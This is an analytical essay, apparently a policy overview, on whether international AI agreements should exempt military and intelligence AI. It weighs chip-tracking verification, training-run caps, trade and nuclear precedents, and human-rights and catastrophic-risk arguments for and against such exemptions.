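# National-security exemptions for military and intelligence AI in international agreements

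## What a national-security exemption does and what AI verification would check

A national-security exemption frees military, defence or intelligence activity from an agreement's duties or inspections. Many agreements on sensitive technology contain one. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both do, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the weapons programmes of five recognised nuclear powers outside inspection. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the most dangerous AI development and let states check one another's compliance, but none is in force. Anyone drafting one would have to decide how to treat armies and intelligence agencies, which also use AI.

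### Why AI is dual-use

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Nearly all technologies do, so the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, sort them by two other properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy rely on the technology. Nuclear technology has only a few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's forces. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected that military AI would look like civilian AI and would be part of so many other capabilities that an inspection might expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

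Purchasing records since then fit the forecast. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, companies that also sell their models to the public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the resulting prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the department's classified networks. Commercial models also run on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Some of these models are tuned for government, and security levels differ between systems. Still, the department mostly buys general products and can swap them. By September 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, it had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of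 competitors.

The Chinese evidence is more fragmentary and comes largely from procurement documents. These show the People's Liberation Army adopting the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One notice from March 2025 is for a cyber training range that works with "DeepSeek and other large models", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Military and civilian users also share hardware. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found the Chinese military and its affiliates using and seeking chips from the American company Nvidia, though Reuters could not tell whether the chips had left the United States before Washington restricted their export. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*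 (2025) points out that these restrictions are aimed at military users but also affect harmless ones.

### What an agreement might limit, and how anyone would check

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They consider it important because a state seldom wants to restrict itself unless its rivals do the same, and a promise is unlikely to change what anyone does if nobody can detect cheating.

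An agreement might, for example, limit the size of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Developers train and run models using compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing they supply. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. (FLOP/s measures how fast a machine works.) The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Size is a crude measure of risk, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat it as only sometimes a proxy. They use it partly because it gives inspectors something definite to check.

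Chips are easier to track than the data and algorithms that AI progress also depends on, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while chips are physical objects that few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines. An inspectorate could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Of the eight proposed agreements the paper compares, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations.

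Scher and Thiergart describe how verification might work. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Each operator keeps a register of what its chips have been doing. A verifier then re-runs a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the register is accurate. Finally, the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This last step requires the register to cover every chip, because a forbidden run could otherwise use the chips that were left out.

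A cap on training runs alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore pairs chip controls with limits on research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight top-end chips' worth of capacity to develop, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to spot, and many ideas need them, since what works in a small test often fails at scale. For smaller ones, Scher's list of 28 possible mechanisms relies on people and paperwork as much as hardware, including whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors and code reviews.

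An agreement might instead restrict particular uses, such as letting software decide when a weapon fires. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed inspecting only the subsystems of a drone that AI must not control, and leaving the rest of the machine closed. Harack and colleagues are doubtful about such agreements, rating detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a very limited degree today and still only to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. They judge that rules for computations in data centres are unverifiable now but would be verifiable after the same five years. This second judgement assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it, so it doesn't rely on an exemption. The checks would, however, need equipment that nobody has yet installed at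 scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates them as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

### The kinds of exemption

A scope exclusion places an activity outside the agreement, so no duty applies to it. The Council of Europe's convention treats national defence this way. An inspection exemption leaves the duty in force but stops anyone from checking certain sites or materials. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to transfer their weapons to others, but they open only the facilities they choose to list to inspectors. A third type of exemption excludes only what is "exclusively" military, the word used in the EU AI Act. The wording matters because militaries also buy commercial models, and on its face the Act still covers a product sold to both an army and the public.

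Suppose an agreement capped the size of training runs. With a scope exclusion, a defence ministry could lawfully train a model of any size. With an inspection exemption, a run above the cap would break the agreement, but inspectors could not enter the building to check. A foreign rival might see little difference between the two. However, a whistleblower or an intercepted message could expose a breach only under the inspection exemption, because the scope exclusion would make the run lawful. If the exclusion covered only facilities used exclusively by the military, a commercial data centre with some army customers would stay open to inspection, but one that served only the army would not.

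All of these could create exempt compute, meaning chips that an agreement leaves uninspected because a military or intelligence body uses them. This conflicts with Koopmanschap and Barten's starting principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. (They set aside questions of law and sovereignty, so they do not discuss what to do with a state that refuses.) An inspector enforcing a cap on all large training runs does not need to know what a model is for, but if military runs are exempt, somebody has to decide which runs are military. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism concerns attempts to control military AI in particular, which also require someone to distinguish it from civilian AI.

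Under a self-judging clause, only the state that invokes the exemption decides whether it applies. The best-known test of such wording comes from trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances. When Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia, Russia replied that the clause put the matter beyond review. In April 2019, a World Trade Organization panel disagreed, holding that the clause is not totally self-judging, but it accepted Russia's use of it. This was the first review of the exception, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The United States was the only other member to argue against review, and has long held that no tribunal may examine the exception, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's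 *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019).

In an AI agreement, the same choice of words would determine what happens when a government declares that a data centre is military. If the clause is self-judging, the declaration is final. Otherwise, the other parties can at least demand evidence, and a panel or inspectorate can reject the claim. A narrow exemption that each state interprets for itself may therefore be wider in practice than a broad one that an outside body interprets.

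### Arms control and agreements on general technology

Many security agreements have no military exemption because they regulate armed forces, and an exemption would leave them with nothing to cover. Vaynman and Volpe's cases include the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each scrapped a whole class of missiles while the other's inspectors watched.

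Agreements on a general-purpose technology tend to start with its civilian uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states without nuclear weapons make fissile material, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency can verify its peaceful use. The two European texts on AI govern a technology that hospitals and banks use, and they exclude defence. These are only a handful of cases, and there is at least one large exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that ordinary industry handles, yet governments agreed to give its members a right to short-notice inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No state has ever used that right, as Scher notes, so it is less reassuring than its wording suggests.

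There are reasons both to exempt the military from a verified cap on AI training and to include it. The cap would cover a general technology, which points towards an exemption. But it would be meant to prevent a catastrophe, and Scher counts a secret government project among the main threats that verification would have to address.

National AI rules mostly cover civilian uses and exclude military ones, although nobody seems to have counted how many do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest, with a sample that includes Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the European Union. It reports that statutory carve-outs for defence and national security are frequent and "recur across the sample", with the EU AI Act as the clearest case, but it gives no figure. The survey deliberately leaves out defence and security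 instruments because governments often keep such rules unpublished, and a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. It therefore supports the claim that legislatures writing civilian AI law often exclude the military, but it cannot show whether other rules bind the military instead.

It also does not cover the United States or China, since Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer. An agreement on frontier AI needs those two states most. It remains unclear whether they would refuse to sign without an exemption, and how useful verification would still be to everyone else if they got one.

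## The case for exempting military and intelligence AI

Some researchers would leave military AI out of a first agreement even though they recognize its dangers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities. They also expect armies to compete more fiercely than companies do and to take greater risks with new technology. They would still regulate civilian AI first, and they describe how an agreement limited to it might work.

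### A plan for civilian AI alone

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's regulator enforces them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

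Certification could require a country to write the import ban into its law. States would then punish violators by default, and would have to act together to avoid it. National regulators would inspect leading AI companies, so foreign inspectors would seldom enter them, although a state could ask the organisation to monitor its firms. This protects trade secrets but gives a rival less assurance than the chip counts and re-run computations that Scher and Thiergart describe, because certification would cover the regulator rather than any particular data centre.

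The plan covers only civilian AI, which it defines as every system except those "built under the direct authority of the state" for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive work. On that definition, a model that a company builds for the public stays civilian even if an army later buys it. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on the technology's "application context", which would make the same model military once the army uses it. The two tests classify the general-purpose commercial models that the US Department of Defense now buys differently, so a treaty's drafters would have to choose between them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, uses the first test. It excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, on the grounds that these will probably need "a distinct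 regulatory approach".

### Companies do most frontier development

The first argument for this exclusion is that if companies train nearly all of the most capable models, rules for companies cover nearly all of the risk. Including the armed forces would then add a lot of difficulty for little extra coverage. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that in 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American firms about $47 billion. They also expect civilian rules to influence armies indirectly, because military technology relies on civilian suppliers and because civilian safety standards could become the benchmark for military systems. The investment figures are old, but the Pentagon's reliance on commercial models for classified work fits the argument.

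An agreement with this exemption could weaken the private-sector lead it relies on. If companies face a cap on training and the defence ministry does not, the ministry becomes the obvious place for a training run above the cap, whether it builds its own data centre or hires a company to work under its authority. Trager and colleagues recognise that the lead may not last, saying that the private sector leads "at least for now".

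They call military regulation urgent, want governments to pursue it alongside civilian regulation, and think that monitoring techniques tested on companies could later be used on armies. That is a reasonable case for excluding military AI from a first agreement, particularly one whose standards cost companies little, since there would be little to gain from moving a project into a ministry to avoid them. It is a weaker case for excluding the military from a strict cap, where there would be much more to gain. Harack and Trager have since turned to the harder problem of governing military AI. In their later report on verification, Harack and colleagues attribute the focus on civilian AI to civilian institutions having driven the frontier, and they describe the governance of military AI as underexplored.

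### What powerful states would sign

The bargaining argument has three premises. States with strong armed forces would refuse an agreement that covered those forces, an agreement without those states would achieve little, and an agreement on civilian AI alone would still reduce some of the danger. Trager and colleagues support the first premise with the record of arms control, which they describe as often unsuccessful and usually slow. They conclude that these difficulties should not delay civilian rules. In a shorter summary, they add that "even a very partial international consensus", perhaps among a few major players, could be enough to start, because the trade restrictions would give other states a reason to join.

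Nuclear history offers some support for starting small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recounts that the first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The agency's model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding, and by Belfield's count 178 of the 193 UN member states now belong to the agency. But it was mainly inspections of civilian nuclear activity that expanded, and the weapons programmes of the recognised nuclear powers remained exempt. The precedent therefore shows that limited inspections can become thorough, but it gives much less reason to expect that they will later extend to military activity.

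An exemption may also fail to persuade a government to sign. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, on the early 2026 meeting, describes a US administration that rejected binding international AI rules and new governance bodies. A government with that position gains little from a military exemption, because it also objects to the civilian rules. Supporters can reply that a trade-based scheme does not need every state at the outset, and Brookings saw signs that Washington might accept voluntary commitments. But a group without the United States would have to threaten to ban products built on American AI, and few economies could easily do without those products.

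The type of exemption this argument supports depends on what a state objects to. An inspection exemption should satisfy a state that objects only to foreign inspectors, but a state that objects to any limit on its armed forces will accept only a scope exclusion. A negotiator who accepts the argument should therefore offer the smallest exemption that secures a signature, which requires knowing what the other side actually objects to.

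### What inspectors might learn

The secrecy argument starts from the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness that proves a state is complying can also expose its capabilities and weaknesses. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this tradeoff to explain why states so often pay for arms races that an agreement could prevent.

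Their model has two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other watches. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* for a probability *λ* of acquiring new arms. Success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, the other state still detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is the total value that the agreement preserves for the two sides compared with its collapse, *G* is what the first state gains by becoming armed compared with being caught, and *δ*, which is less than 1, discounts future payoffs. An agreement without inspections is possible only if

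*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the most that the first state can expect to lose by cheating, which is the value of the agreement multiplied by the probability that the cheating is detected. The right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost. If satellites and spies can detect cheating reliably, *τ* is high and the agreement can hold without inspectors. If they can't, the first state can admit inspectors, which raises *τ* but also weakens its position in any later war or arms race. If inspections weaken it enough, the inspecting state does better by breaking the agreement and using what it has learned. No level of inspection then works, because any level that would deter cheating would also leave the inspected state too exposed.

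Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races, which account for nearly two-fifths of the world's military build-up over the last 200 years. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France insisted on them to ensure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, although the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged the tradeoff mild.

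For AI, Harack and colleagues expect the severity of the tradeoff to depend on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance, and how much the rival already knows. For example, an inspector who confirms that every chip is at its declared address also obtains a list of targets for sabotage or cyberattack. An army that considers its chips vital will want to keep that list secret.

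None of this shows that an agreement with uninspected military sites would hold. Coe and Vaynman explain why states reject agreements but do not recommend exemptions. The warship limits survived without inspectors because the ships were visible, whereas Harack and colleagues think that one state cannot reliably learn what computations another is running. In the model's terms, *τ* would be low for a training run inside a closed military data centre, and exempting the centre from inspection would keep it low. Harack and colleagues also expect workable compromises between openness and secrecy for most of the agreements they study, using methods that reveal little beyond compliance. Governments' attitudes to inspection can also change. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book on arms control that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead a state that expects deception to take a calculated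 risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

A defender of exemptions can answer that those methods need at least a year of preparation, and perhaps several, so an agreement signed sooner would have to leave sensitive sites closed. Outsiders can also partly observe a state's investment in computing and electricity, which gives them a rough idea of how much it could be hiding. This answer is fairly good if the closed sites are too few and small to hold a forbidden run, and poor otherwise.

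Even at its strongest, the secrecy argument supports exempting military and intelligence AI only from inspection, not from the limits themselves. Promising to keep training runs below a cap reveals no military secrets, but the declarations and visits needed to check that promise could.

### Who has authority over defence

European institutions justify their exclusions on grounds of competence, the legal power to make rules on a subject. They argue that an international body has only the powers its members gave it, that the members kept defence for themselves, and that other law already governs defence. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act makes all three points. It cites the EU's founding treaty, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility of Member States", and calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in lethal force and other military activities.

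The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, has a similar limit. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence in line with the organisation's founding Statute. The Commission does not give that reason for the convention's national-security exclusion, which rests on an understanding that states will still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions. The competence argument therefore explains the exclusion of defence better than the exclusion of intelligence work.

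The most direct argument for excluding military and intelligence AI entirely is that a body without legal power over defence cannot impose duties on armies, let alone inspect them. But this argument depends on the charters of two European organisations. A new treaty between the United States and China would take its authority from the two governments, which are free to limit their own forces, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they scrapped their intermediate-range missiles.

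Other law may not fill the gap either. The recital names no rule on how large a model a defence ministry may train, and outsiders cannot check the unpublished national rules that Schwab and colleagues mention. Supporters can fairly reply that they want a different forum, not an absence of rules, and Trager and colleagues likewise call for separate processes for civilian and military AI. But the exclusion is then only as good as a separate agreement on military AI, and states have yet to conclude one that limits military training runs.

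### An IAEA or a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI

Other proposals borrow from nuclear institutions. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world may need "something like the IAEA" for AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. The phrase doesn't specify how such a body would deal with armies. The 2023 plan for civilian AI describes an "IAEA for AI" as covering both civilian and military uses, and sets it aside as a long-term goal. But it also notes that the actual IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons.

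Belfield's version is the most detailed. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor large training runs and promote access to the technology. Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, it would monitor companies and computing clusters directly, and might eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield thinks this is practical because there are few chip suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

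Following the nuclear model would not automatically exempt military AI. The IAEA's Statute forbids the use of its assistance "to further any military purpose", whereas Belfield's equivalent test is whether anyone is developing or deploying frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way, which could apply to a defence ministry as easily as to a company. The agreement would create an exemption if its drafters also copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that may keep a dangerous capability and states that may not. Belfield acknowledges that the chips agreement could be criticised as unfair in the same way as the treaty, but replies that critics must also consider the US-led export controls that already restrict chips worldwide. The agreement would at least offer China, which those controls target, a way to regain access.

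Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency is likely, citing the difficulty of controlling the technology's spread (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Belfield answers a similar objection by arguing that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. This argument applies to new training runs but does little to address models that people have already copied.

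Belfield also expects an agency made up of US allies to be more likely than one that includes China. Such a body might keep advanced chips away from states with weak rules, but it would not let the US and China check each other's training runs, military or civilian.

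## The case against exemptions

Two groups oppose national-security exemptions for different reasons. Human-rights organisations worry about governments using AI to spy on people or to make decisions about them in secret. Researchers who expect AI to become catastrophically dangerous worry about anyone building such a system. A treaty could satisfy one group but not the other. For example, a cap on training runs with no exemptions would still let a security service run facial recognition on a crowd, because that takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

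### Restricting rights without excluding the military

Human-rights law already allows for security concerns. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, lets a state restrict privacy or free expression on national-security grounds. But the restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and a court can rule that it fails these tests. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains similar tests.

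The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, relied on these rules while governments were negotiating the Council's AI convention. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* argues that a blanket exclusion is unjustified and proposes two alternatives. The convention could either not mention national security and let national courts weigh it against people's rights, or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, subject to the usual tests.

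Defenders of the exclusion can reply that European armies must respect human rights whatever an AI treaty omits. Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, which also opposes blanket exemptions, agree in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that human-rights law still applies to defence. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, a clause that would be pointless if the convention did not apply to war. CINGO answers that the AI convention is also open to countries outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States and Japan, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind.

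Not all of these organisations want military AI to follow the same rules as civilian AI. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, an early proposal for the EU AI Act by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), kept an exclusion for certain military operations and objected mainly to the exclusion for national security. Fanucci and Connolly's *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, a later joint statement by ECNL and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, opposed blanket exemptions for military AI as well, and asked for risk and impact assessments before and during its use. It accepted that each state could still regulate its own forces, but argued that a patchwork of national rules would not work because defence policies affect one another across borders.

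*Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) is the latest statement of this case. It followed a UN meeting on military AI in June 2026 in which the United States and Israel took no active part. The paper proposes starting from the principles that states have already accepted for AI in general, and adding special rules where military work truly needs them. Like supporters of exemptions, the rights groups accept that armies may need different rules, but they want some duty to apply in every case and somebody outside the ministry to judge the exceptions.

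### Security claims in practice

The rights groups also object that national security has no clear limits. In an EUobserver opinion piece, *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, ECNL complains that the term "means different things to different people". It adds that no one can know in advance that a tool will be used only for national security, since developers build the same system for a drug investigation as for a bomb threat. Its example is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. Pegasus was nominally a national-security tool, but governments also used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents.

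The objection that "national security" is too vague is somewhat overstated, because the EU's top court has given a working definition that centres on threats such as terrorism. Vagueness can also work against a government. *The AI Act National Security Exception* suggests that the exception might have less impact because national security is hard to separate from public security. But this limit depends on a court with the power to decide, which a self-judging clause would rule out.

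A Spanish case over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, shows how broad security claims can become. Civio, a transparency group, noticed errors in the program's results and asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents but withheld the code as intellectual property. The security argument came later, in court. According to the judgment that ended the case, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a government technology official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws, reach data on victims of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The first judge accepted the security argument in 2021 and, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022), also saw a danger to national defence.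 An appeal court agreed in 2024.

The Supreme Court overturned both rulings in September 2025 and ordered the government to hand over the code. According to Civio (2025), the judges accepted that disclosure can be risky but held that courts must weigh the specific risks in each case. Otherwise, security would become an automatic veto on every request for source code. The legal ground was public security, but Civio and others call it national security, which lends some support to the complaint about loose terms.

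Serbia's Social Card system uses about 135 items of personal data to alert social workers to changes in the circumstances of people on benefits. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, report that the government refused on national-security grounds to show the algorithm to the country's equality commissioner. A member of parliament got a similar answer, according to European Data Journalism Network's *Serbia, algorithmic discrimination rehearsals*. The ministry gave the campaign group Initiative A 11 different reasons, including information security and trade secrets. The group's own account, *The continuing saga*, says that about 44,000 people lost social assistance in the Social Card law's first two years. The information commissioner twice annulled the ministry's refusal and told it to explain why secrecy mattered more than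 the public's right to know, but at that point the group still did not have the code.

Neither dispute involved an army or an AI treaty, so they are weak evidence about how a defence ministry would treat a cap on training. But they show officials invoking security to protect welfare software, which has little connection to it. They also support restricting exemptions more than abolishing them. Spanish law had a security exception throughout, and the exception became reasonable once a court insisted on weighing it. However, that took seven years, and a forbidden training run would finish in far less time.

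### Whether the rights argument fits a cap on training

A human-rights court asks whether a state interfered with somebody's rights more than security required. A cap on training protects the public at large, and a run above it may harm no identifiable person until much later, if at all. Human-rights law therefore gives little guidance on how large a model an army may train. It does apply to some of the work that goes into military AI. Joris and colleagues point out that collecting faces or messages for a military dataset engages the right to privacy wherever the finished system ends up. But an inspector enforcing a cap would count FLOP, and could find a run compliant even though its data came from illegal surveillance.

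A treaty could still borrow the argument's structure by binding everyone and requiring a state to justify each departure. But even a justified departure from a training cap might be the event the cap was meant to prevent. A court can order a government to end a surveillance programme and compensate the victims, but it may have no remedy for a dangerous AI system that is already running.

Withdrawal clauses would suit an AI agreement better than exemptions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both let a party leave if it discloses the extraordinary events that forced it to. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members could fall behind a country outside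 the agreement that started building one. A government that feared for its security could then leave openly, whereas an exemption would let it exceed the cap in secret. Withdrawal clauses are still far from perfect, as the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The objection about definitions applies more readily here, because a general-purpose model has no settled purpose during training. Drafters could avoid the problem by exempting a list of facilities instead of purposes, but inspectors would still not know what happened inside them.

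### If one dangerous system is enough

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries". His essay, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, gives little argument for this. A fuller case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a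 monitored facility.

One argument against exemptions is that "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". The argument concerns systems that their own developers cannot control, so it applies equally to companies and armies.

An agreement on air pollution that covered 95% of emissions would deliver most of the benefit of a complete one. Partial coverage of AI is worth much less if a single project anywhere can cause the disaster, because that project could be in the uncovered 5%. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so exempting even 1% would leave some 200,000 uninspected.

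Supporters of exemptions can rightly reply that fewer projects still means fewer chances of disaster, and that a delay is worth having. But the delay could be short if the exempt body is already close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A defence ministry that could hire a leading company's staff and use its models might not take much longer to catch up.

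The argument also depends on which danger one fears most. Someone worried mainly about terrorists using a public model to design a pathogen could reasonably prefer that a dangerous model be kept in a guarded military laboratory. That person would see an exemption as a less serious gap in the agreement than would someone who fears losing control of the model itself.

### Where forbidden work would go

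A strict cap would push forbidden work towards exempt military sites, where secrecy is easy to justify. There is no AI agreement on which to test this prediction. Nuclear testing is a suggestive precedent, because it continued underground after the 1963 treaty banned tests elsewhere. A government that signed because it feared the technology would have less reason to cheat, but it could still move a project to an exempt site if it suspected its rival of doing the same.

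Intelligence services could perhaps monitor the exempt sites instead, as satellites, overflights and seismographs monitored compliance with the arms agreements that Belfield recalls from the early 1970s. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because the cooling equipment stands out. But a cluster of 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features.

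Finding a large military data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Electricity use might help to distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one, but Scher and Thiergart warn that measuring a whole data centre's power draw does not work if it also hosts other power-hungry computing. The remaining sources of evidence are informants and intercepted messages. These might well expose a big project with many staff, but a government that learned of a breach from a spy could hesitate to reveal its evidence.

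Intelligence services can replace inspectors only if the exempt sites are too small for a forbidden training run. Finke assumes that an agreement's members could not switch off one another's AI and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under those conditions, a government would lose little from a forbidden run that nobody could prove.

### What each state wants to know about its rival

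An exemption would weaken each party's assurance that the others were complying, even if no forbidden work moved into exempt programs. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want proof that the others have no secret projects. They doubt that states could provide it by volunteering chips for monitoring, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a similar concern and suggests early agreements against secrecy, with powers tracking the location of all AI chips. Exempting military work would leave suspicion in place where it was strongest. American inspectors could learn that Chinese companies were keeping to the cap without knowing whether the Chinese military was. Each side might then prepare its own training run as insurance, even if both had complied so far.

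This argument gives each state a reason to want access to the other's military sites, but no reason to open its own. If access must be mutual, a government has to decide whether it is more worried about what its rival is hiding or about revealing its own secrets.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) tries to make that choice easier. It argues that states could keep superintelligence projects away from the chips that run military AI, so inspectors could visit the projects without seeing the military chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly recommend keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites. Such separation seems feasible at present because the Pentagon mostly buys models that companies have already trained. But the same chips can usually run a finished model or train a new one, so inspectors would need some assurance that a closed military cluster was only running finished models.

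*The Manhattan Trap* also predicts that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets, because a treaty on superintelligence would be so valuable to them. Their willingness depends on whether their leaders believe superintelligence is dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that signed a milder agreement for other reasons would have less incentive to let foreign inspectors into its bases.

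## The case for inspecting military AI under special rules

A third approach would hold military and intelligence sites to the same limits as other sites but, because inspectors can expose secrets, would check them by methods that reveal less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this approach in a draft treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. Article VII lets countries go on using AI chips as long as an international agency can verify that the chips are not being used for forbidden work, and it allows the agency to use different methods at different sites.

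The drafters argue that a data centre that once trained frontier models may need closer monitoring because it could contribute more to a forbidden training run than other sites could. They add that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitors in their data centres. Some of these centres are large enough to fall under the treaty even though they do nothing related to AI. The monitoring agency could use less invasive methods there, but it would still have to confirm that no dangerous AI work was taking place.

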